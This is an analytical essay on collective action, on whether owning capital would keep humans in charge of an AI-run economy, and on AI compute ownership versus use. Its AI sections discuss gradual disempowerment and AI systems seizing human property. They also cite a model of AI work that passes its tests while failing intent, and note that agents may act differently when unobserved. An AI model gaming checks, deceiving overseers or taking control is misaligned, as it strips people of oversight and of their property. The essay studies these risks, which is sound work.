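|---|---:|---:|
| Total gain or loss | +$1.4 to 2.7 billion | −$1.0 to 3.4 billion |
| Average gain or loss | +$100,000 to 190,000 per farm | −$3 to 10 per person |

The sugar programme costs sugar users, including food manufacturers, $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Producers gain less than users lose, so the economy loses about $1 billion a year overall. The average farm gains at least 10,000 times as much as the average person loses.

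The largest farms gain far more than the average farm. The biggest 1% of about 14,000 sugar farms planted 25% of the acreage in 2022. If gains are proportional to acreage, each of these 140 farms gains between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year from the programme. An earlier edition, GAO's *Sugar Program* (1993), estimated that 1% of farms received 42% of the growers' benefits in 1991.

These figures are approximate. GAO took the totals from studies published between 2000 and 2020, and its average per farm assumes that processors pass all their gains on to growers. That is reasonable because at least 11 of the 13 processors were co-operatives or belonged to owners who also had sugar farms. Land rented from three landlords counts as three farms, so the average gain per farm business is probably higher. But correcting for these problems could not close a gap of 10,000 to one. In 2025 Congress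 raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar, which acts as a price floor, from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound.

Sugar, however, is an unusually favourable case for Olson, and it is well known because the small group won so much. GAO cites a 2017 study that found sugar had by far the highest trade protection of any American good. Many other industries have few producers but no such protection, so being a small group can't be enough to win it.

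The losing side also includes some large companies. Food manufacturers could lose up to $1.8 billion a year if they had to absorb the higher sugar prices, and sugar makes up about a tenth of the cost of materials for confectionery. They are few enough to organise and have done so. In *Government Accountability Office Report Calls for Reforms to the U.S. Sugar Program*, the Alliance for Fair Sugar Policy used GAO's findings to press for changes. Their failure so far may have more to do with how hard it is to change any existing policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues found in their study of lobbying. Manufacturers told GAO that they passed most of the cost on to their customers, which would also give them less reason to fight.

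### How large groups organise

Large groups do sometimes act, but Olson thought they usually had to compel members to contribute or give a separate reward to those who did. Taxes are the obvious form of compulsion. He believed most unions also needed some kind of compulsory membership to survive.

A separate reward, often called a selective incentive, goes only to contributors. In Olson's account, doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and the association could then spend their dues on lobbying. He called the political power of such organisations a by-product of their other activities. Their membership figures can therefore overstate support for the cause, since some people may join only for these benefits. Those members' dues still help pay for lobbyists.

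A large group can also divide itself into small ones. In a national federation of local branches, each branch may be small enough for members to notice who hasn't turned up. In the sugar industry, the growers' co-operatives can pay for lobbying out of their revenue, so individual growers don't have to decide each year whether to contribute.

Someone may also organise a large group for personal rewards, such as a salary, fame or public office. Political scientists call such people political entrepreneurs. Ralph Nader became famous in 1965 with a book about dangerous cars, and Congress passed a federal car safety law the following year, although most motorists had never joined a campaign for one. Politicians can play the same role by promising a large group a benefit in return for its votes. Voting takes each supporter much less effort than running a campaign, so this may work even when nobody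 would give money.

### Why a larger group may have the advantage

Esteban and Ray (2001) point out in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* that it would be foolish to divide one's enemies if small groups were always more effective. They use a formal model to show when larger groups win more often. In the model, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort by all groups, as in Tullock's contest formula with m = 1. Each member chooses how much effort to contribute, taking everyone else's effort as given.

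The result depends on how quickly extra work becomes more burdensome. Esteban and Ray measure this with α, the percentage by which the burden of one more hour rises when a member works 1% more. If α is 0, every hour is equally burdensome. If α is 1, the burden of an extra hour doubles when a member's hours double, and if α is 2, it quadruples. The result also depends on whether members have to divide the prize, like a sum of money, or can all enjoy the whole of it, like a shorter working day.

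Suppose a group of 800 competes with a group of 100 for equally large prizes. Solving the model for this case gives the larger group these chances of winning:

| How the cost of effort rises | Members divide the prize (%) | Each member enjoys the whole prize (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| α = 0 | 11 | 50 |
| α = 1 | 50 | 74 |
| α = 2 | 67 | 80 |

The smaller group has the advantage only in the top left cell. There each member of the larger group has an eighth as much to gain as a member of the smaller one, and nothing offsets this. When each extra hour of effort is harder to give than the last, the smaller group's members struggle because each of them has to do so much, while the larger group can divide the same work among more people. A campaigner who has already given 40 hours this week will find another hour much harder to spare than someone who has given one.

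Esteban and Ray argue that this should help large groups most when people contribute time, since a day has only 24 hours. A rich group can give money instead, and each extra dollar may be little harder to give than the last. They therefore expect to see large groups in disputes over welfare benefits and small ones in disputes over tariffs. They add that when members have to divide the prize, each member of a larger group still ends up with less, even if the group wins more often.

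The model's weakest assumption for a case like sugar is that a member's first bit of effort is almost no burden. In the model, a consumer who loses $5 a year may therefore contribute a fraction of a cent, and hundreds of millions of such contributions add up. In practice, just finding out about a campaign takes more effort than that, so she contributes nothing. The model is more convincing for groups whose members each have enough at stake to find out.

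### Size or stakes?

Sociologists had often found more protest in larger groups, such as more student demonstrations at larger universities in the United States in the 1960s. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) attribute this to benefits whose cost doesn't rise with the number of people who share them. Olson's argument is correct, they say, if a benefit costs twice as much to provide for twice as many people. But a campaign for a new law costs about the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million. For such benefits, a larger group has more people who might pay and doesn't need to raise more money.

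In one of Oliver and Marwell's examples, one person in 100 is both willing and able to pay the entire cost of a benefit. A group of ten then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. If software costs $125 and every member is willing to give $5, it takes 25 members to buy it. In one distribution that Oliver and Marwell use, the average is still $5 but some members are willing to give much more than others. The smallest number who could cover the cost is then 15 in a group of 100, nine in a group of 1,000 and seven in a group of 10,000.

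These few large contributors still have to find each other. Oliver and Marwell think they often can, because very rich people tend to know each other, and the residents most threatened by a new motorway live close together along its path. Oliver and Marwell expect little action when the people who care most are scattered at random.

The disagreement with Olson is partly about whether the total stake or each member's stake stays the same as a group grows. He is right that each firm will do less when more firms share the same $10 million, because each has less at stake. But when newcomers bring their own stakes, nobody else's shrinks. In the tariff example, five consumers with $2 each at stake would be just as passive as ten million, while ten million people with $2 million each at stake would include many willing to pay for a campaign. Sugar consumers are probably passive mainly because each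 loses so little, and less because there are so many of them. The food manufacturers who share their interest are the kind of large contributors that Oliver and Marwell have in mind.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments also suggest that large groups don't necessarily fail. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) describes a game in which each player received ten cents and could put money into a common fund. Every cent in the fund paid half a cent to each player. People contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. One plausible reason is that each cent contributed produced 20 cents for a group of 40 but only two cents for a group of four, at the same cost to the giver. In a different game, the N-person Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated less in larger groups.

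Real benefits often grow quickly with the first contributions and then level off, as when a village needs its first well much more than its fifth. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested a game of this kind and found that middle-sized groups cooperated more than small or large ones.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) challenge Olson most directly in *Public good provision by large groups*. They ran experiments with up to 100 people in which contributors got almost no return from their own contributions. The large groups still provided the common benefit much as small groups with higher individual returns did. This is good evidence against the claim that people give nothing once their own effect becomes negligible.

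Laboratory evidence is weaker when applied to sugar consumers, because people in a laboratory know that the common fund exists, and someone has already organised it and asked them to contribute. Outside the laboratory, most of the difficulty may come earlier, in getting people to notice that they have a common interest.

### Large groups that won

Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues that consumers and other scattered groups have won policy battles much more often than Olson's theory suggests. Trumbull drew on cases from several countries, including farm policy in Europe and drug regulation in the United States. In his view, an interest group's main problem is convincing officials that its demands are legitimate, and organising members is less important. Industries find this hard because their financial motive is obvious. Consumers' demands are easier to present as serving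 the public interest, and activists, regulators and even some companies may take them up even if consumers don't organise.

This fits the finding that citizen groups did rather well against business in Washington. It also explains why the sugar industry's opponents emphasise the cost to poor households as well as to confectioners. But Trumbull's examples have the same weakness as the sugar case, since a set of notable victories doesn't show how often large groups win. His argument also depends on someone taking up the cause. Regulators can take up drug safety more easily than a few extra dollars a year on groceries, because patients' deaths attract attention.

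### Discounting for mobilisation

Adding up what a group's members hold assumes that they would use it as one person would. A more realistic figure for what the group can bring to a contest is:

x = μR

R is the members' total resources, and the mobilisation rate, μ, is the fraction they commit. The mobilisation discount, 1 − μ, is the fraction they do not commit.

Suppose the ten million consumers could spare $100 each, or $1 billion in all, and the five firms could spare $40 million each, or $200 million in all. The consumers then hold 83% of the money. If one consumer in 1,000 gives $10, the consumers raise $100,000, a mobilisation rate of 0.01%. If the firms commit 0.5% of their money, they raise $1 million. The consumers' share of the money committed is then 9%, so Tullock's formula with m = 1 gives them a 9% chance of winning.

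The simplest way to estimate μ is to divide the resources a group committed in past contests by the resources it held at the time. Using only the contests it entered would make the estimate too high, since the group may have stayed out of others because it expected to lose or because it was already satisfied, as Korpi argued about strong unions. A researcher could instead first list every occasion when a proposal clearly threatened the group's interests, then check whether the group responded, and count the times it did nothing as zero.

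Researchers can also use Olson's condition without a record of past contests, by estimating what each member stands to gain and counting those who would profit even if they paid for an entire campaign alone. If a sugar campaign cost $2 million a year, each of the 140 largest farms might qualify, and perhaps a few food manufacturers, but no household would. The researchers would then have to check whether these members know each other or already belong to the same organisation, as Oliver and Marwell's argument requires.

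Changes in the law can show how much μ depends on organisation. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ended compulsory fees for public employees who did not want to join a union. Researchers can estimate how much compulsion had added by comparing contributions before and after such a change, in places it affected and places it did not. Experiments could provide similar estimates for voluntary groups. An organisation could ask a random selection of supporters for money, tell some of them that a large donor had already paid half the cost, and compare how much each set of people gave.

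None of these methods will give a precise figure, and small errors matter a lot when μ is close to zero. If one consumer in 100 gave $10, rather than one in 1,000, the mobilisation rate would still be only 0.1%, but the consumers would match the firms' $1 million and have an even chance of winning. A sudden scandal or a good organiser could easily raise the share of consumers who give by that much. Esteban and Ray's model also implies that μ depends on the opponent, because each side's effort affects what the other gains from trying harder, so an estimate from one kind of contest may be wrong for another.

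Even without a good estimate of μ, a researcher can check whether it is likely to have changed. If it stays the same, a group that doubles its resources doubles what it commits, so the undiscounted total still shows the trend. If the same wealth passes from ten families to a million households, the total doesn't change but the mobilisation rate probably falls. Dispersed shareholders, for example, could together outvote a company's managers but seldom do.

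## Would owning the capital keep humans in charge of an AI-run economy?

Human influence over the economy could shrink even if no AI system seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another, as when firms that profit from replacing workers lobby for laws that help them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

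People often argue that humans would stay in charge because they would still own the machines. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. If wages fell to almost nothing, that money would go to the owners of capital, who could live on it, decide where to invest it and elect company boards. Ownership would keep humans in charge only if they kept most of the capital and could use it to control what companies do.

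### The example of the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would be enough, even if the change were peaceful and the law protected everyone's property. He compares humans in an AI-run economy to Europe's landowners before the Industrial Revolution. They held most of the capital of their time, dominated politics and lived on rents. Industry needed large investments, which they were well placed to make. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost most of their relative power. Millidge gives five reasons to expect the same of human owners:

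- The most valuable kind of capital changes. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. An AI-run economy may depend on assets that hardly exist yet.
- Investors can't buy a share of everything. Much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new firms, and many of these are closed to outsiders or grow by reinvesting their own profits.
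- Owners can't capture all the value their capital helps to create. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. He couldn't do this to a factory owner whose profits he had no way of predicting. Independent AI systems could likewise keep some of what they earned and invest it.
- Growth dilutes the original owners. If newcomers keep even 1% of the new value and reinvest it, the owners' share falls again in every round.
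- Managers know more about a company than its investors do and pay it closer attention. The gap would be wider if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than any investor could follow.

Millidge's claim fits the history of landowners as a class better than that of individual families. Many aristocrats stayed rich, especially those with coal or city land, and the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people around 1880. Landowners also lost power for reasons unrelated to dilution, such as wider voting rights and cheap American grain. Their decline shows that the owners of old capital can lose their dominance peacefully, but it is weak evidence of how fast this would happen to humans.

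### How fast would the human share fall?

Millidge's argument about dilution is easy to put into numbers, although the arithmetic here is our own and not his. Suppose that all capital earns the same return, g, and that its owners reinvest everything, so total capital also grows at rate g. Suppose too that a fraction L of the return on human-held capital ends up with non-human holders, such as AI-run companies that no human owns or governs. Each year, the human share of capital is then multiplied by:

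(1 + g(1 − L)) / (1 + g)

If humans start with all of the capital, worth £100, and it doubles in a year, the return is £100. With L at 10%, £10 of this goes to non-human holders. Humans then have £190 out of £200, or 95%. After another year like this they have 95% of 95%, or about 90%. The number of years until the human share halves depends on both L and g:

| Part of the return lost (L) | Capital grows 5% a year | Capital grows 100% a year |
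|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,455 | 138 |
| 10% | 145 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 29 | 2.4 |

Faster growth makes the human share halve sooner, but the size of the leak matters more. With a leak of 1%, total capital would have to grow more than 10^30-fold before the share halved, compared with four- or fivefold for a leak of 50%. Millidge is right that any leak eventually dilutes the owners, but a small one might never matter in practice. He believes that existing owners have historically captured less than half of the value in new sectors, which would put the leak above 50%.

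Humans could become far richer while their share of capital fell. In the case with a 10% leak and 100% growth, human-held capital grows to almost 6,000 times its original size by the time humans' share has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome "relative disempowerment", because people remain wealthy but direct a shrinking part of the economy. They also describe an absolute version, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land rises as fast as total capital, a group whose share of capital has halved can afford only half as much land as before, however much its wealth has grown.

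People also spend some of their returns. This lowers the human share more slowly than if the same money went to non-human holders, because spending also slows the growth of total capital. If humans own everything, spending doesn't change their share. Once other holders exist and reinvest all their returns, the ratio of human to non-human capital falls each year by the factor in the formula. Suppose humans start with 99% of the capital, capital earns 100% a year, and humans spend half of their return. Their share falls to 50% in about 16 years, compared with about two and a half if the same money had gone to non-human holders.

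The assumption of equal returns leaves out Millidge's points about new kinds of capital and closed firms. If human-owned capital earned 5% a year and other capital earned 7%, with all returns reinvested, a human share of 99% would fall to 50% in about 244 years, even if no ownership leaked away from humans.

One scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) is a "dual" economy, in which humans and autonomous AI systems build up capital side by side. The AI systems respect human property, but the human share still shrinks towards zero because the human part of the economy grows more slowly. The scenario is not a forecast and has no timetable.

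Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to autonomous AI systems has the same effect on inequality among a country's residents as income going to foreigners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is therefore a useful parallel, although its outside owner is foreign and human. In the simulation, the foreign owner reinvests untaxed profits and comes to hold almost 70% of the country's capital. Taxing those profits slows the change, as does a public fund that invests the tax revenue in shares. A government could use the same tools to reduce the flow of wealth to non-human owners, provided it could identify and tax them.

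### Who would own the AI systems?

New entrepreneurs break up old fortunes because investors need their skills and have to let them keep part of the company. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that this source of turnover would disappear once the entrepreneurs were themselves capital that people could own and leave to their heirs. If a person owned the AI system that founded a company, that person would get the founder's stake, and L could be close to zero.

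The comparison with the aristocracy faces a serious objection. Industrialists were free people who kept their profits, whereas everything a steam engine earned went to its owner. Millidge's prediction requires AI systems to be more like the industrialist than the steam engine, and he agrees that humans could prevent dilution by not allowing AI systems to earn and invest on their own account.

Some legal scholars want to allow something close to this for the sake of safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals that humans don't share, which could lead to violent conflict. In a commentary for LawAI, they propose letting such systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain basic claims in court, to make large-scale harm less likely. Humans would deliberately give up some of their share of the capital in return for a safer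 relationship. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI systems, acknowledges that these companies could come to control much of the economy. It argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for disempowerment are mostly political.

Capital can also leak away without any AI system owning anything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model AI work that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails to do what people wanted. The amount of such work is:

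leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × AI labour

Alignment is 1 if the AI systems do exactly what people intend, and the verified share is the part of their work that people can check. With alignment of 0.9, a verified share of 60% and 1,000 units of AI labour, the leak, or wasted work, is 40 units, a tenth of the 400 that go unchecked. If AI labour grows tenfold to 10,000 units but people can still check only 600, the verified share falls to 6% and the leak grows more than twentyfold, to 940 units.

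In this model, the leak competes with human consumption and investment for resources, even though measured output may be booming. The leak wouldn't appear in ownership records, because humans would still hold every share. Catalini and colleagues think investing in better ways to check AI work could keep the problem small, so their model doesn't predict that humans must lose.

### Who controls what shareholders own?

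The separation of ownership from control is much older than AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classified 44% of these companies, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by managers who owned very little of the stock. The stock was spread among so many shareholders that none owned enough to challenge the managers.

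In recent years, individual investors have voted only about 30% of the shares they held in American companies, while institutions such as pension funds have voted most of theirs. A shareholder with a tiny stake has good reason to leave voting to others. Suppose individuals own 40% of a company and vote 30% of their shares, while institutions own 60% and vote 90% of theirs. Individuals then cast only about 18% of the votes. Institutions partly solve the problem of scattered ownership, but their managers usually decide how to vote, rather than the people whose savings they invest.

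Some shares carry no vote. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares to the public in 2017. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of the company but holds about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. If AI-run companies sold non-voting shares to everyone on Earth, the public could own 99% of the companies' capital and still be unable to replace any of their directors.

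A minority owner can also have more formal control than its share of the equity suggests. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the AI company OpenAI, held about 26% of the company's equity after a restructuring in October 2025, and new share sales have probably lowered that figure since. But it has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of the size of its stake.

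Even a right to appoint or dismiss the people in charge may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and he returned within five days of his dismissal. A company run by AI systems would have no employees who could walk out, which might make its board stronger. But a board that depended on those systems for its information might not know when to act.

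Shareholders have some influence even without voting, because they can sell their shares. If the share price falls, a buyer may take over the company and replace its managers. This threat gives managers a reason to pursue profit, but much less reason to follow an owner's other wishes, such as keeping human staff or leaving a forest standing. Human owners of an AI-run economy might therefore keep receiving dividends long after they had stopped deciding what the economy should do.

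### Which humans would be in charge?

The human share doesn't show how many people hold it. It would be 100% even if ten people owned all the world's capital. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults held 76% of the world's wealth and the poorest half held 2%.

In the United States, ownership of the capital most likely to gain from AI is especially concentrated, according to figures from Trammell and Patel. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Property, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50%. An ordinary house would do little to help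 build or run robots, so its owner might gain much less from automation than a shareholder.

Private companies make this harder to correct. Their share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small savers usually can't invest in them, so someone who puts her savings into an index fund may still miss the fastest-growing AI firms.

Differences in saving could widen the gap. Suppose two groups of people each own half of the capital, which earns 10% a year. One group reinvests all of its return and the other spends half. The savers' share rises to 90% in about 47 years, while the human share stays at 100% throughout. According to Trammell and Patel, this process tended to correct itself in the past because a growing stock of machines made workers scarcer and raised their wages. They expect the correction to fail once production no longer needs workers. In the long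 run, almost everything would then belong to the families that started rich and saved the most, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

A few very rich owners would find it easier to act together than billions of small shareholders. Concentrated ownership could therefore help some humans keep control of AI-run companies, while leaving everyone else with almost no control. Whether "humans" are in charge depends on both how much of the capital humans own and how it is distributed among them.

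### Could people keep an income without work?

People without capital or work would depend on others to support them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but catastrophic worst case in which a small elite owns the AI systems and no longer needs other people as workers or soldiers. This elite would have no incentive to support a basic income and might undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms.

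In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think this kind of worry may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, including many who are old, disabled or destitute. They do not think such transfers will inevitably stop. Rich taxpayers already make one another pay, because their taxes fund the courts that punish anyone who cheats.

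Existing transfers such as pensions are encouraging but imperfect evidence, because pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them once worked, and younger people expect to need a pension themselves. Governments also still depend on taxes from a large workforce. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Oil states often pay their citizens generously, though, so the comparison gives more reason to worry about people's political influence than about their income.

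Governments could spread the gains in ways that also give people some control. Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control over capital they give individuals:

| Scheme, from least control to most | What people could do |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Hope that the owners keep giving |
| Universal basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Vote for a government that is itself a shareholder |
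| Universal basic capital | Receive dividends and vote as shareholders themselves |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Redirect, shut down or destroy particular machines |

With the kill switch, citizens who no longer worked could still stop production, as strikers do, by switching off their machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a badly implemented switch would be dangerous. They use it mainly to show how far control could extend.

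The ranking is approximate. A public fund with a large stake and a determined democratic government behind it might influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each. Basic capital could also consist of non-voting shares, which would give people income but no control over the companies. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, or ownership would concentrate again. They find that a basic income paid from capital taxes could reduce income inequality just as much, but it would leave ownership unchanged and give owners a reason to avoid the tax and lobby against it.

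These schemes mostly move capital or income between humans. They could spread the human share among many more people, but they wouldn't stop that share from falling unless the government also taxed non-human holders or bought back what they owned.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

Owning the capital would do little to keep humans in charge if AI systems could simply take it. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems that owned property themselves would have a selfish reason not to. An AI system that helped to rob humans would have to worry about being robbed next, and investment could collapse in the meantime. Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it by force, but that would make everyone else's property less secure.

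Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to want to trade with humans for labour, such as maintaining data centres. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains that his argument differs from theirs because it would still apply if humans did nothing but collect rents.

Assadi also describes three cases in which property rights would not protect humans. A single AI system far more powerful than everyone else would face no threat from others, and AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly would not need property rights to avoid conflict with each other. Property rights might also survive for AI systems but not for humans. Assadi thinks gradual progress would make these outcomes less likely, because AI systems would become part of the existing economy before they were strong enough to replace it. He puts the chance of a runaway increase in AI ability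 from software improvements alone at 5–10%.

The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. Assadi notes that British rulers let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, but that colonists in Tasmania took everything from people with whom they shared no legal system. The Cherokee are a harder case for his argument because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted many of its farming methods, yet the government expelled them from their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was costly and not in America's interest. But white Americans continued to buy, sell and inherit land with confidence. If owners can clearly distinguish their own property from an outsider's, they can rob the outsider without making one another feel unsafe. AI systems might be able to distinguish their property from humans' in the same way.

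Even secure property rights would not guarantee that humans stay in charge. AI systems could respect those rights while humans' share of the economy fell and human shareholders lost track of what their companies were doing.

### What evidence would decide it?

The share of profits that never reaches humans is the easiest part to measure. Researchers could take a sample of companies in which AI systems make most decisions, trace each company's profits to their final recipients, and record how much reaches a human or an organisation that humans govern. If 99.9% of profits still reached them after several years of rapid growth, Millidge's fear of dilution would look exaggerated. Even a human share of 98% would be a warning if a growing part of the profits stayed in companies with no human owner.

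Another useful sign is whether automation still depends on human savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) analyses the point at which investment in automation can finance itself without money from workers. Past that point, workers could no longer slow automation by refusing to fund it. Wealthy human owners might still receive the profits, so this sign concerns workers' influence more than human influence in general.

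A test of whether owners can steer an AI-run company has to have them ask for something the company would not otherwise do. Researchers could have shareholders in a randomly chosen half of a group of such companies tell their companies to give up a profitable product, then compare the two halves a year later. If the instructed companies had stopped selling the product and had not moved the business into a subsidiary, owners would still have influence. If the companies ignored the instruction but still made money for their owners, that would support Millidge and Kulveit's side.

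Evidence on transfers could come from places where governments need few workers. Pensioners have too many other sources of support to be a good test, so the most informative cases would be groups that neither work nor vote and have no powerful relatives. If governments kept paying these groups well through recessions and changes of leadership, that would strengthen the case for Trammell and Ho's optimism.

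Assadi's claim is harder to test before it matters. Researchers could run simulated markets in which AI agents could seize another group's property, and vary whether the agents own anything and how easily they can make secret agreements. If Assadi is right, the agents should steal less when they have property to lose and more when they can coordinate perfectly. The most useful version would mark the victims as clearly different from everyone else, because his argument is weakest in that case. Good behaviour in a simulation would still be limited evidence, since AI systems may act differently when the property is real and nobody can stop them.

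## Does owning AI compute mean controlling its use?

Owning compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, does not always mean controlling its use, though it might seem to give firmer control than owning shares in a company because anyone standing next to a chip can switch it off. The companies that own most of the world's AI chips rent many of them to AI developers, who decide what the chips do. Estimates of who has the most compute therefore depend on whether they count owners or users.

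### Why count chips?

Every AI system needs compute, both for training and each time someone uses it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues (2024) that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies can supply it. Large data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Compute is excludable because whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it, whereas many people can use copies of the same algorithm at once.

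Researchers add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can do 1,299 trillion, so 100,000 of them equal about 66,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, so a chip that spends half its time waiting for data counts as much as an equally fast one that is always in use.

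### Estimating who owns the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, infers them from company accounts. It divides chip makers' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. Nvidia has said that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI checks these shares against what the customers spent on buildings and equipment. For example, if Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13%. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as owned by those companies.

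Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

The Chinese figure is one of the least certain because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Since the world total was about 20 million, including the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 6.5% and 13%. Epoch AI also has no full breakdown of who owns about a quarter of Nvidia's chips.

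Some chips in the total were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

### Counting the same chips by user

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a second set of estimates, which assigns compute to the developers who use it. The table combines figures from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the last column gives the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure for use.

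| Company | Owned | Used by its AI lab | Range for use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 |

OpenAI barely appears in a count of who owns AI compute, but it could probably use more of it than any other AI lab. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total if 16 million were running. Much of the rest ran other services, such as the systems that choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram.

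The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a chip count using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same result.

The figure for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, involves much more guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that about 69% of Google's chips were running, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also considers shares of 32% and 67% plausible, which would give 1.1 million and 2.3 million. Nobody outside Google can therefore say with confidence whether DeepMind or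 OpenAI had more compute.

Ownership and use of compute can also change at different rates. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start out using 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the total. If they rented all the compute they used, the ownership figures might hardly change.

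### Colossus 1

Counting AI compute by owner can give a very different result from counting it by user. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, filled the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 230,000 Nvidia chips, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with xAI's Grok.

Epoch AI lists xAI as the owner of Colossus 1. It lists xAI as the site's user until May 2026 and Anthropic as the user after that. This change alone would cut xAI's compute by 43% and raise Anthropic's by 23% if applied to the figures for the end of 2025, although no chips changed owner.

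Even before the deal, the ownership figures probably overstated Colossus 1's value to xAI. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Musk explained, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic badly needed chips. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

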